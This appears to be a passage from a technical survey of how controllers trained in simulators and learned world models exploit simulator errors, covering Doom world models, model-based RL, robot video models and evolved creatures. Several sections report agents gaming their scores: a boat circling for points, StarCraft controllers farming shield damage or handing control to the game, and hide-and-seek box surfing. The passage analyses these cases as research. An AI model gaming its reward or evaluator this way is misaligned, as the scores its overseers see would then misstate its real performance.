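Dann, Mansour and Mohri, in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, aim the fitting directly at exploitable errors. They treat it as a game in which one player picks a simulator and the other picks the controller whose two returns differ most:

min over simulators, max over controllers, of |J_real(π) − J_sim(π)|

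The absolute value also counts underestimates, which can cause a good controller to be overlooked, although they do not help a bad one get selected.

Playing the game directly would require measuring the real return of every candidate controller, so the paper replaces that search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem called the Error-MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard way to describe a control problem by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The Error-MDP keeps the real machine's states, actions and transitions, but the reward at each step is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's prediction and the real outcome. A controller trained on this reward learns to reach the situations where the simulator's predictions are most wrong, so in the machine example it would run the machine at full speed.

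The central theorem bounds the worst gap over all controllers by γL times the highest return in the Error-MDP. The paper calls this a duality, although the proof goes in only one direction. If no controller can collect much error, none can have a large gap. But a controller that collects a lot of error may still have a small gap, because the errors may cancel out or have no effect on the reward.

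To estimate the error, Dann and colleagues train a second neural network, the critic, to give real next states higher scores than simulated ones. They use the difference in scores to reward a controller that collects new data. These data improve the simulator, and the cycle repeats. In practice they also mix in the reward for the actual task, because otherwise the controller might mostly collect data on something like the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen over.

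They tested prediction accuracy on five simulated control tasks, from a pendulum with three state variables to a running robot with 23. They deliberately included few examples from sensitive regions, such as ground contacts and joint limits, in the initial data. The baseline was a standard simulator fitted to these data. The new method reduced the typical prediction error in the sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. It also reduced the average error over all regions in four of the five tasks. On the pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081.

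This comparison favours the new method, because it could collect new data while the baseline was limited to the biased set. Additional data of any kind might have produced some of the improvement. A fairer control would have given the baseline the same number of new samples from randomly chosen states.

In a further, fairer experiment, both methods got a million steps in the target environment. The baseline used them to collect data with a controller that pursued only the task reward. The team then trained new controllers entirely inside each learned simulator and ran them in the target environment. Controllers trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, which included balancing a pole on a cart and swinging it up, but those trained in the baseline's simulators failed on three. Both methods produced their final simulators by ordinary likelihood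 fitting, so the difference comes mainly from the data each one collected.

The "real" environment in these experiments was itself a physics simulator, so the results do not cover sensor faults, wear or damage. The method also works only if the controller is allowed to experiment where the model is poor. On the invented machine, that would mean running the machine at full speed until it broke down, perhaps more than once.

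### Plans that sit on the limits

MPC limits how far errors build up because each new plan starts from fresh measurements. Suppose a heating model is off by 0.2 degrees an hour, always in the same direction. A 24-hour plan carried out without new measurements could end up 4.8 degrees off, whereas hourly replanning starts each plan from the measured temperature. Replanning cannot help if the response comes too late, as when the village hall's heater was already at full power.

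Optimization also tends to push plans to the limits of what is allowed. The cheapest heating plan keeps a room at the lowest permitted temperature, and the shortest path around an obstacle passes it at the smallest permitted distance. If the cost and the limits are all linear and the range of possible plans is bounded, some optimal plan always lies at a corner, where at least as many limits are active as the plan has free variables. The controller can exactly satisfy limits on its own actions, such as the heater's maximum power. But other limits apply to predicted quantities, such as the room's temperature, and a small error in the model can make the real system violate them.

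Suppose a plan sits exactly on k limits on predicted quantities. If the prediction errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side, each limit holds with probability one half, and the chance of violating none is 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 10, that is about 0.1 per cent. The chance is the same if the plan sits on a single limit for ten steps and the error at each step is independent of the others.

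A safety margin keeps the plan some distance from each limit. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ and the margin is mσ, the chance of violating none of the k limits becomes Φ(m)ᵏ, where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal number is below m.

| Active limits | No margin | Margin 1σ | Margin 2σ | Margin 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% | 79% | 98.7% |
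| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | 10% | 87% |

The margin needed grows slowly with the number of limits. A controller that must have a 95 per cent chance of violating no limits needs a margin of 1.6σ for one limit, 2.6σ for ten and 3.3σ for a hundred. In the village hall, if the temperature forecast had a standard deviation of half a degree, a 2σ margin would mean aiming for 21 °C instead of 20 °C. With 5 °C outdoors, that would take about 7 per cent more heat.

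Assuming independent errors is pessimistic for a plan without margins. If one wrong parameter causes all the errors and pushes them the same way, the limits hold or fail together, and the chance of violating none stays at 50 per cent however many are active. Assuming symmetric errors is optimistic, because a missing physical effect can push every prediction towards the unsafe side. A bias of 1σ reduces a 2σ margin to an effective 1σ, and for ten independent limits the chance of violating none then falls from 79 to 18 per cent. The optimizer adds to the bias, because plans score best where the model places a limit too generously.

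How much a violation matters depends on the limit. People are unlikely to notice a room that is a tenth of a degree too cold, but a pressure slightly above its limit may shut down a plant. An evaluation should report the size of violations as well as their number.

### Optimal controllers with almost no tolerance for error

A controller can also be fragile without going near any limit. Few machines have a sensor for every state, so the controller often has to estimate some states with a model. Control theorists solved the ideal case decades ago. In this case, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the system is linear, the cost is quadratic in the states and control signals, and the disturbances are Gaussian. The optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the states from noisy measurements and a fixed set of gains to turn the estimates into actions.

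By the mid-1970s such designs were disappointing their users. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall a classified study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. The simulation was more detailed than the linear model used to design the controller.

If sensors measure every state without noise, the optimal controller is robust. The machine's response to each control signal can drop by half or rise without limit, and the loop remains stable. Engineers call this tolerance the gain margin. In 1978 John Doyle showed that the guarantee disappears once a Kalman filter supplies the states. His example has two unstable states and measures only one of them. Let m be the real response to the control signal divided by the modelled response. The loop becomes unstable when

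m > 1 + 1/(df), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

where q is the weight on keeping the states small and σ now stands for the assumed strength of the disturbances. With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, and a response 1 per cent stronger than modelled makes the loop unstable. Larger values shrink the margin towards zero. Even as q and σ approach zero it never exceeds 6.25 per cent.

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) repeated the example with a controller that acts ten times a second and with q and σ at 1,000. The optimal controller became unstable if the response was 0.07 per cent stronger than modelled. They then let a simple learning method search for a controller from 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they calculated each candidate's average score from the model's equations instead of estimating it from many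 simulated runs. The best controller it found scored 8.3 per cent worse than the optimum and tolerated an increase of only 1.1 per cent. They warn that a controller trained by reinforcement learning in simulation could be unstable on the real machine.

An error of 0.07 per cent would hardly change the score of a cautious controller, and few accuracy tests would detect it, but it changes the optimal controller's score from the best possible to one that worsens without limit. The simulation lemma does not rule this out, because it assumes bounded rewards. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) reports a less extreme failure with a physical pendulum, using one controller trained on a simplified linear model and another trained on a detailed one. The controller from the simplified model balanced the pendulum in both simulations but failed in the laboratory, while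 the other coped with small mismatches.

Doyle's example is harsh partly because the same disturbance pushes both states. If the designer instead assumes a very strong disturbance that enters at the same point as the control signal, the filter relies less on the model and the wide margins return. This is the idea behind loop transfer recovery, one of the first remedies.

Control theorists also changed what they optimized. Under H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced in 1981, the designer limits how strongly the closed loop can amplify a signal at any frequency. If the amplification at the point where modelling errors enter is at most A, the loop stays stable for every stable error whose own amplification is below 1/A. A loop with A = 5 therefore tolerates any such error below 20 per cent. The structured singular value μ, which Doyle added in 1982, makes the test less conservative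 by accounting for which parts of the model are uncertain. Safonov and Fan describe the development as a shift in the field's main interest from optimality to robustness.

H-infinity control can also be formulated as a game, in which the opponent looks for disturbances that hurt the controller. The roles are reversed in Dann and colleagues' game, where the opponent looks for a controller that exposes the simulator's errors. The H-infinity designer gives up some performance in the model in return for a guarantee that covers only errors of the assumed size and kind.

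Some machines are hard to control well whatever the method. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower limit on how far any controller learned from a fixed set of recordings falls short of the optimal one. The limit is high when performance is sensitive to small errors in the model's parameters and the recordings contain little information about those parameters. Variants of Doyle's example therefore need a great deal of data, even if the controller uses a longer history of measurements. For some other systems, no controller is robust. Lee and colleagues recommend collecting data on the parameters that matter most for control, and considering how hard a machine will be to control before its design is fixed.

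## Experiments with learned simulators, where the truth is known

Researchers can measure simulator exploitation without a physical machine. They treat a video game or physics program as reality and train a neural network on recordings of it to serve as the simulator. They can then run any controller in both programs as often as needed to measure its sim-to-real gap with little sampling error. This gap comes only from the network's mistakes, whereas on a real robot it would also reflect worn gears, late sensor readings and small differences in setup between trials.

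The drawback of this control is that the results are about learned simulators. A network goes wrong mainly where it has few recordings to learn from, whereas a hand-written simulator goes wrong mainly where its equations leave something out. The experiments can therefore show that a search finds a simulator's errors, and how it does so, but not how often this happens in hand-written simulators. They do not give a reliable rate for learned simulators either, because many of the papers introduce a remedy, and researchers who do so have a reason to pick tasks on which the unprotected method fails.

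### Monsters that stopped firing

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scenario from the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player can step left, step right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. An average of 750 over 100 runs counts as solving the task.

Their system has three components. The first, V (for vision), compresses each frame of the game into 64 numbers. The second, M (for memory), is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It takes the current 64 numbers, the player's action and its own memory, and predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. The third, the controller C, computes the player's move as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers and the contents of M's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random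 play, trained V and M on them, and then used M in place of the game. An evolutionary search adjusted C's weights so that the player would survive as long as possible in M.

In early experiments, the search found controllers whose movements kept the monsters in M from ever firing during some runs. When a fireball started to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. These movements have no such effect in Doom. M was trained only on random play, and unusual movements could put its memory into states from which no fireball followed. Such movements were easier to find because 1,024 of the controller's 1,088 weights applied to M's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

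Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by making M more random. M produces a mixture of several bell curves and draws the next frame's numbers from it, so one part of the mixture can represent a monster that fires and another a monster that holds its fire. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the draw almost always gives the most likely outcome, and above 1 it gives unlikely outcomes more often than M's learned probabilities imply. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. The table gives average scores and their standard deviations.

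| Temperature | Score in M | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, random play scores 210 in the game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard had scored 820.

The first row shows mostly plain model error, although it looks like the most extreme exploitation in the table. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in M never fire, whatever the controller does, so the search had nothing to learn from. Random play would also score close to 2,100 in M, and its sim-to-real gap is therefore about as large as the trained controller's. Exploitation is defined as the difference between these two gaps, which here is almost zero.

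The fireball trick works only if M responds to a series of moves in one particular way. Randomness varies M's responses, so the trick often fails and its average score drops. Dodging is less affected by this variation, and it also works in the game. As the temperature rises from 1.00 to 1.15, the score in M falls by 227 points while the score in the game rises by 224.

Too much randomness lowers the controller's score in the game. At a temperature of 1.30, the search produced a controller that took fewer risks and scored much more consistently, but averaged only 753. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that with still more noise, the task in M becomes too hard for the controller to learn anything. The temperature is also difficult to choose. Scores in M are misleading because they are highest at the lowest temperature, so Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only from scores in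 the game. Choosing a temperature this way for a physical machine would require a trial at every setting.

### Real return during optimization

The Doom table compares finished controllers, but other experiments track both returns during the search. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) uses six simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine that stands in for reality. The method repeatedly runs the current controller in MuJoCo, usually for 3,000 time steps, fits a neural network to all the data collected so far, and then improves the controller inside the network until the predicted return stops rising. On a swimming task with a single network, the predicted return rose in each round while the real return fell.

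They then trained 5, 10 or 20 networks on the same data and drew each simulated step from one of them at random. Real returns improved as the number of networks grew, most clearly for a running robot and a four-legged one. The networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data, so their predictions tended to match where the data determined the answer and to differ elsewhere. A controller that relied on one network's mistake was therefore likely to lose its advantage as soon as another network was drawn. The improvement is good evidence that the search had been exploiting mistakes specific to individual networks, but this method would not remove mistakes common to all of them.

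In one side experiment, they ended each round of optimization according to the controller's real return, which a physical project could rarely measure so often. This rule was too cautious to be the best one, and the controllers explored too little to supply good data for the next network. A temporary fall in real return can therefore be worth accepting if new data follow and a bad controller can't break anything.

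Offline RL uses a fixed set of recordings, with no new data collected during training. *MOReL* (2020) trained controllers for four simulated robots from recordings of a million time steps each. For three of the four, when the search in the learned simulator had no safeguards, real return could fall quickly after a few hundred steps of improvement. Before the fall, the controllers often did as well as those from the best methods that use no simulator. Stopping early would have kept most of the benefit, but someone with only the recordings cannot tell when real return peaks.

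The same paper also shows that a learned simulator can help produce a much better controller. When the simulator heavily penalized unfamiliar situations, simulated and real return rose together. From recordings of a hopping robot whose controller earned about 1,000 points, the search produced a controller that earned 3,642.

These curves locate the decline by the number of optimization steps and do not say how accurate a simulator must be to avoid it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a worst-case answer for systems with finitely many states and actions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's one-step error, measured as total variation distance, is at most δ. Then the simulator and reality cannot disagree about two controllers by more than ε points each, in opposite directions, as long as

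1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

The left-hand side is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With an error of 1 per cent and ε = 1, the limit is 10 steps. Planning over 100 steps with the same guarantee requires an error of 0.01 per cent.

Experiments with short simulated runs fit this pattern. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) started its runs from recorded states and limited them to 1 to 15 steps on the hopping task. The finished controller's returns in the network and in the physics engine were highly correlated. Across the tasks, the network tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) checked predicted against actual returns on a single task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences, which it attributes to the short planning horizon and replanning at every step.

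Short runs do not always prevent this exploitation, however. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapted the code of the short-run method and tested nine configurations on a simple balancing task. In some, the controller earned a high reward in the learned simulator but almost none in the true environment.

Whether a controller exploits a simulator's errors can depend on one training setting. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal D in a network fitted to recordings of an expert controller. The training reward included a penalty for uncertain predictions. When the penalty's weight was 0.5 or less, the controllers earned high rewards in the network by exploiting its errors. A weight of 1 largely prevented this. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation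 Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced the setup and also found that a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the reward in the network and the reward in a physics simulation. But the stronger penalty also lowered the reward in the network, so a narrower gap alone does not mean a better controller.

### Failures at the edge of the data

A controller's real return can rise and then collapse even when the simulator is perfect, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the controller exploited simulator errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced only the learned simulator in a standard offline method with the true physics. The controllers should have improved if simulator errors had been the only problem, but most got much worse. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the scores of a two-legged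 walker trained on three sets of recordings fell from between 88 and 115 to between 7 and 8. A one-legged hopper dropped from 113 to 6 on one set and from 104 to 72 on another. A running robot's scores hardly changed on two sets out of three.

The cause lies in how these methods estimate long-term reward. Many RL algorithms learn a value Q(s, a), the return they expect after taking action a in state s, and update it from the value of the next state s′:

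Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the controller would take in s′. Offline methods often start simulated runs from recorded states and cut them off after k steps, to keep errors from building up. Some states can then be reached only on the last step. The algorithm uses their values to update earlier states, but no run ever continues from them, so it never corrects those values themselves.

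Suppose every step earns at most 1 point and γ is 0.99, so no state is worth more than 100. If the initial guess for one of these edge states is 300, the state before it gets a value of about 1 + 0.99 × 300 = 298. The controller seeks high-value states, so it heads for the edge. At other states a visit would expose the error, but the run ends when it reaches an edge state, so the guess there isn't corrected. Since one network usually supplies all the values, raising the neighbours' values can also raise the guess at the edge, and the estimates can then grow without limit.

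Sims and colleagues reproduced this with a point moving on a plane, whose next position is its current position plus the action. They used the exact equation as the simulator and cut runs from 30 steps to 10. The real return improved for about 25 rounds of training. The controller then began to aim for places from which it had never tried an action, and after about 160 rounds its performance collapsed. Supplying the correct values at only the edge states solved the problem completely, though these were just 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

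The size of the value estimates points to this explanation on the robot tasks too. The learned simulator would have had to produce rewards of around 100 million per step to account for them, but its rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties for simulator uncertainty had worked on this benchmark mainly by accident, because simulators also tend to be uncertain near the edge of the data. The true physics has no uncertainty, so the penalty fell to zero and the fault appeared.

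The edge explanation does not cover every case. Ha and Schmidhuber's evolutionary search used total survival time and no value estimates. Kurutach and colleagues plotted the sum of rewards over whole simulated runs, so the rise in their predicted return came from the network's predictions. The cause of the decline in *MOReL* is less clear, because the curves for the unprotected search show only real return. Sims and colleagues treat simulator error as a separate problem and note that learned simulators for the main benchmark tasks are very accurate. Exploitation may matter more where the simulator is less accurate.

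An engineer can distinguish a simulator error from a failure of the learning algorithm by running the finished controller in the learned simulator for a full-length episode and adding up the rewards. A total that is high in the simulator but low in reality indicates a simulator error. If the total is poor even in the simulator while the value estimates are enormous, the learning algorithm is at fault.

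### Robot controllers trained in video models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to robot arms, using networks that generate video. The controllers are usually vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The video network predicts what the camera would see after each movement, and another network classifies whether the task has succeeded. A simple error in the controller's favour would be a video in which the gripper closes on a banana that the real gripper would have missed.

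Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *WoVR* using LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, as reality. They fitted a video network to 1,500 recorded runs of the initial controller and then trained the controller inside it. During training, the success rate in the video network could keep rising while the success rate on LIBERO lagged behind. They then recorded 1,000 runs of the improved controller and refitted the network, and the two success rates moved closer together.

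The refit helped mainly because its data included situations that the improved controller reached. On two groups of tasks, the initial controller succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time, and training in a network fitted to its 1,500 runs raised this to 75.8 per cent. Refitting the network with another 1,000 runs of the initial controller added only 1.7 percentage points, whereas 1,000 runs of the improved controller added 6.7. Training in the flawed network improved the controller even without the refit, so the network's errors limited progress but did not reverse it.

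The gains also carried over to physical robots. Jiang and colleagues tested two arms on three tasks each, with 30 trials per task. Their method raised average success from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent on a Franka Panda and from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent on the less precise AgileX Piper. An earlier method that also trains in a video network, but without the refit and other safeguards, reached 64.5 and 18.9 per cent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the earlier method gained little on the Piper because of exploitable errors in the video, but the difference between 17 and 14 successes in 90 trials is too small to support an explanation. Neither method lowered the success rate on any of the six tasks.

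*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a similar gain on four physical tasks, where RL with feedback from a world model raised average success from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent. Training in a learned simulator may even work better than training in a hand-built one. *World-Gymnast* (2026) found RL in its video model more suitable for real use than RL in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator of robot manipulation, although its examples of this are qualitative.

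The walking robot in Singh's audit is the clearest recent failure, and it involves no video. Its simulators had no falls to learn from, whereas Jiang and colleagues' 1,500 runs came from a controller that often failed.

Video networks still tend to err in the controller's favour. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted with true success rates for four controllers on simulated two-armed tasks. The straight line fitted to the results of existing networks was

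predicted rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087

On this line, a controller that succeeds 10 per cent of the time appears to succeed about 18 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time appears to succeed 91 per cent of the time. The networks showed completed tasks after grasps that had failed. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) likewise found that both networks it tested made physical tasks look easier than they were, though it used only five real runs per controller and task. Such errors are dangerous when a controller is being optimized, because it is rewarded for failed attempts as if they had worked.

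Some world models nevertheless rank existing controllers very well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success across six general-purpose controllers, and *WoVR+* (2026) reports 0.97 across six pairs of task and controller. Neither test included a controller optimized in the model being tested, and the *WoVR+* correlation was measured before any RL. As in the invented batch of a thousand controllers, a rare fault can leave such a correlation almost unchanged and still determine which controller scores highest. A harder test would measure the correlation again after training, using controllers selected for their success in the model.

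A simulator can also match a controller's real success rate but mispredict how the controller fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduced how controllers fail, at what stage of the task they fail, and which scene changes turn success into failure, and it found substantial gaps. In one example from *WMPO* (2025), a physical robot had to fit a square onto a stick. The predicted video was accurate until the last frame, which didn't show the square getting stuck.

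## Case reports from hand-written physics engines

Somebody can find and correct the particular lines of code that cause errors in a hand-written simulator, whereas a learned simulator's errors lie somewhere among a network's weights. Many of the published examples come from two collections of anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 from researchers who use evolutionary search, which repeatedly selects the best-scoring candidates and copies them with random changes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from machine learning more widely, several in the words of the researchers involved.

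### Free energy from a crude time step

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that set the torque at each joint. Lehman and colleagues report that some of his swimmers twitched small body parts rapidly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator advanced time by the Euler method, which works well for ordinary motion but builds up errors when things move fast.

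A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Let x be its position, v its velocity and ω its swinging frequency in radians per second. With a time step h, the Euler method computes

x_new = x + h·v

v_new = v − h·ω²·x

Both lines use the old values, as though the velocity and the pull of the spring stayed constant for the whole step. In reality a weight moving outwards slows down during the step, so the method carries it slightly too far. The energy per kilogram is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². Putting the new values into this formula gives

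E_new = (1 + h²ω²) · E

The energy therefore grows at every step, wherever the weight is in its swing. With ω = 1 and h = 0.1 it grows by 1 per cent a step:

| Step | Position | Velocity | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | −0.100 | 0.5050 |
| 2 | 0.990 | −0.200 | 0.5101 |
| 3 | 0.970 | −0.299 | 0.5152 |

A frictionless spring would stay at 0.5. After one full swing, about 63 steps, the simulated one has gained 87 per cent.

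Fast motion gains energy much more quickly than slow motion, because the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(hω²) per second, where h is the time step and ω is the angular frequency. With a time step of one millisecond, a weight that swings once a second gains 4 per cent more energy each second. At five swings a second, its energy grows by a factor of 2.7 each second, and at ten swings a second, by a factor of 51.

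Drag hides the fault when the weight swings slowly. If drag slows the weight by c·v, the weight gains energy overall only when hω² is greater than c. A drag of c = 0.5 would on its own remove 39 per cent of the energy each second. With that drag and the same time step, the weight loses energy below about 3.6 swings a second, as it should, but gains energy above that. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the example suggests why his simulator looked right in ordinary use and why a search for speed produced fast twitching.

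The equations of motion were correct here, so the error was numerical. The spring needs only a small fix, which is to update the velocity first in each step and then use the new velocity to update the position. With this change, the energy in the table's example stays within about 5 per cent of its starting value however long the simulation runs.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different fault, in the collision code. When the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way, an error threw the creature into the air. After he patched such faults, the search produced many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

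### Small bodies and long time steps

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short a time step each body needed, and it gave bodies with more cells shorter steps. The search ended up with bodies of only a few cells, which got long steps. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

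Suppose a simulator models the ground as a spring of stiffness k. A real spring would absorb ½kd² of energy from a cell as it sank to depth d, then return that energy as it rose. If the simulated cell reaches depth d between two collision checks, it meets no resistance on the way down, but the spring still pushes it up, adding ½kd² of energy that the cell never lost. At 1 m/s, a cell can sink 1 mm during a one-millisecond step and 10 mm during a ten-millisecond step, so the longer step can add up to 100 times as much energy.

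The simulator's accuracy thus depended on the body being simulated, and checks on large bodies would have revealed little. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set its time step.

### A brake controller and a force of zero

In 1997 Robert Feldt used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, to design a controller for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. He expected a long search, but Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, report that it almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The programs applied a force to the aircraft's hook that was too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes treated the force as zero.

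The scoring rules explain why a false zero was so valuable. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) lists penalties for letting the aircraft run past 335 metres, decelerate at more than 2.8 g, put more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable or exceed the force limit for its hook. A perfect program gets no penalty points. The last three rules only require a force or a deceleration to stay below a limit, so a false zero satisfies them. Violent braking satisfies the distance rule, provided the overflow corrupted only the reported force and not the simulated motion.

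Some details are also uncertain. The papers describe a runway, whereas the anecdote has an aircraft carrier, and the 1999 paper's description of its simulator and results does not mention an overflow. The 400 controllers in that paper stopped light, fast aircraft too sharply and let some heavy, fast ones overrun. One would expect a real brake to struggle in the same cases, which suggests that Feldt had removed the fault by then. The exact line of code is uncertain too. Integers of fixed size can roll over to zero, as the anecdote says, but the evolved programs could use floating-point numbers, which normally overflow to infinity. Dividing by infinity would then give zero.

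Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, warns that the program that evaluates the candidates must be free of errors. Every candidate depends on it, which makes it "a single point of failure".

### Surfing boxes and vanishing ramps

Reinforcement learning also finds such faults. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. The hiders earn a point at each step if no seeker can see any of them and lose one otherwise, and the seekers earn the opposite. Players can grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The hiders learned to build shelters, then the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and then the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before the seekers could use them.

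The team thought that would be the last stage. After 380 million games, however, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, grab it and ride it to the shelter. Two rules made this "box surfing" possible. The movement action applied a force to the player whether or not the player was on the ground, and grabbing tied the player to the box. For a player of mass m on a box of mass M, the simulator in effect computed

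(m + M) · acceleration = F − friction

where F is the movement force. A person standing on a real box can push forwards only by pushing the box backwards with the same force. The two forces cancel, and the pair goes nowhere. Dharna and colleagues call surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but the OpenAI post they quote attributes it to the actuation mechanism, the rule that turns a player's actions into forces. That is the better description, since the engine correctly worked out the effects of a force that should not have been there.

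The hiders' best trick involved the engine's contact physics. They pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, and it went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. MuJoCo lets touching bodies overlap slightly and separates them with a finite force, so a hard push into a corner could plausibly drive a ramp far enough in to come out on the other side. According to the trade site Packt Hub's summary of the post, the seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

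The surfing case also shows that a fault can go unexploited for a long time. The hiders were locking ramps after about 110 million games, so the seekers played some 270 million more before they exploited the movement rule. If the team had stopped training at 200 million games, it would have seen no sign of the problem.

### Flawed objectives and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues separate cases like these from flawed objectives, where a controller stays within the intended rules but the score rewards the wrong thing. Their example of a flawed objective is a boat-racing game in which the controller circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent more than human players on average without ever finishing the race. In a flawed environment, the objective may be right, but the physics or the software lets the controller meet it in a way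 that should not be possible.

Controllers trained on a benchmark based on battles in the computer game StarCraft II exploited both the reward and the game itself. Mikayel Samvelyan recalls that when his team rewarded damage to the enemy, the controllers let enemy shields recover so that they could damage them again. Jakob Foerster recalls an experiment without that reward in which training seemed to be going well because the scores rose, but the controllers had learned to run out of the area where they were in charge. The game's own, fairly competent program then took over and fought for them.

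Dharna and colleagues count Foerster's case as a flawed environment because the team fixed it by changing the boundary rule. They say they would have counted it as a flawed objective if the team had penalized the handover instead. Classifying cases by how they were fixed makes sense for a game, which has no reality outside its own rules. For a physical machine, a firmer criterion is whether the real machine would respond as the simulator predicts. By this criterion, the surfing box exploits a simulator error, because a real box would not surf, but the circling boat does not, because a real boat could circle in a lagoon and hit targets.

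By the same criterion, some solutions that look wrong are valid. Antoine Cully's team searched in simulation for ways a six-legged robot could walk, including without its feet ever touching the ground. They thought that case was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a valid solution because it doesn't require faulty physics.

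### What anecdotes can establish

Several well-documented cases show that a search can exploit a hand-written simulator. They come from unrelated engines and from both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. In one, video game characters wiggled up vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in a commercial engine. Fixing one fault may only expose another. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

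The collections are not a reliable guide to how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that could seem unsafe. Neither group counted the projects in which nothing went wrong. Dharna and colleagues call such behaviour commonplace, and it may be, but stories chosen for being surprising cannot establish that. Published work has the opposite bias. It omits many cases because researchers usually fix a fault, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised.

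Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to write both collections, so the two are not independent. Details can also change in retelling. For example, in early versions of hide-and-seek, some hiders picked up an object and ran away with it forever. According to Packt Hub, this happened "in rare cases". The account by Dharna and colleagues leaves out that it was rare and adds that the hiders would always win.

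None of these cases included a physical trial. The swimmers and the hide-and-seek players had no real counterparts, and Feldt tested his controllers on 10,000 simulated landings. Known physics implies that these tricks would fail in reality, so the exploitation was recognizable without a trial, but nobody measured how much performance would be lost.

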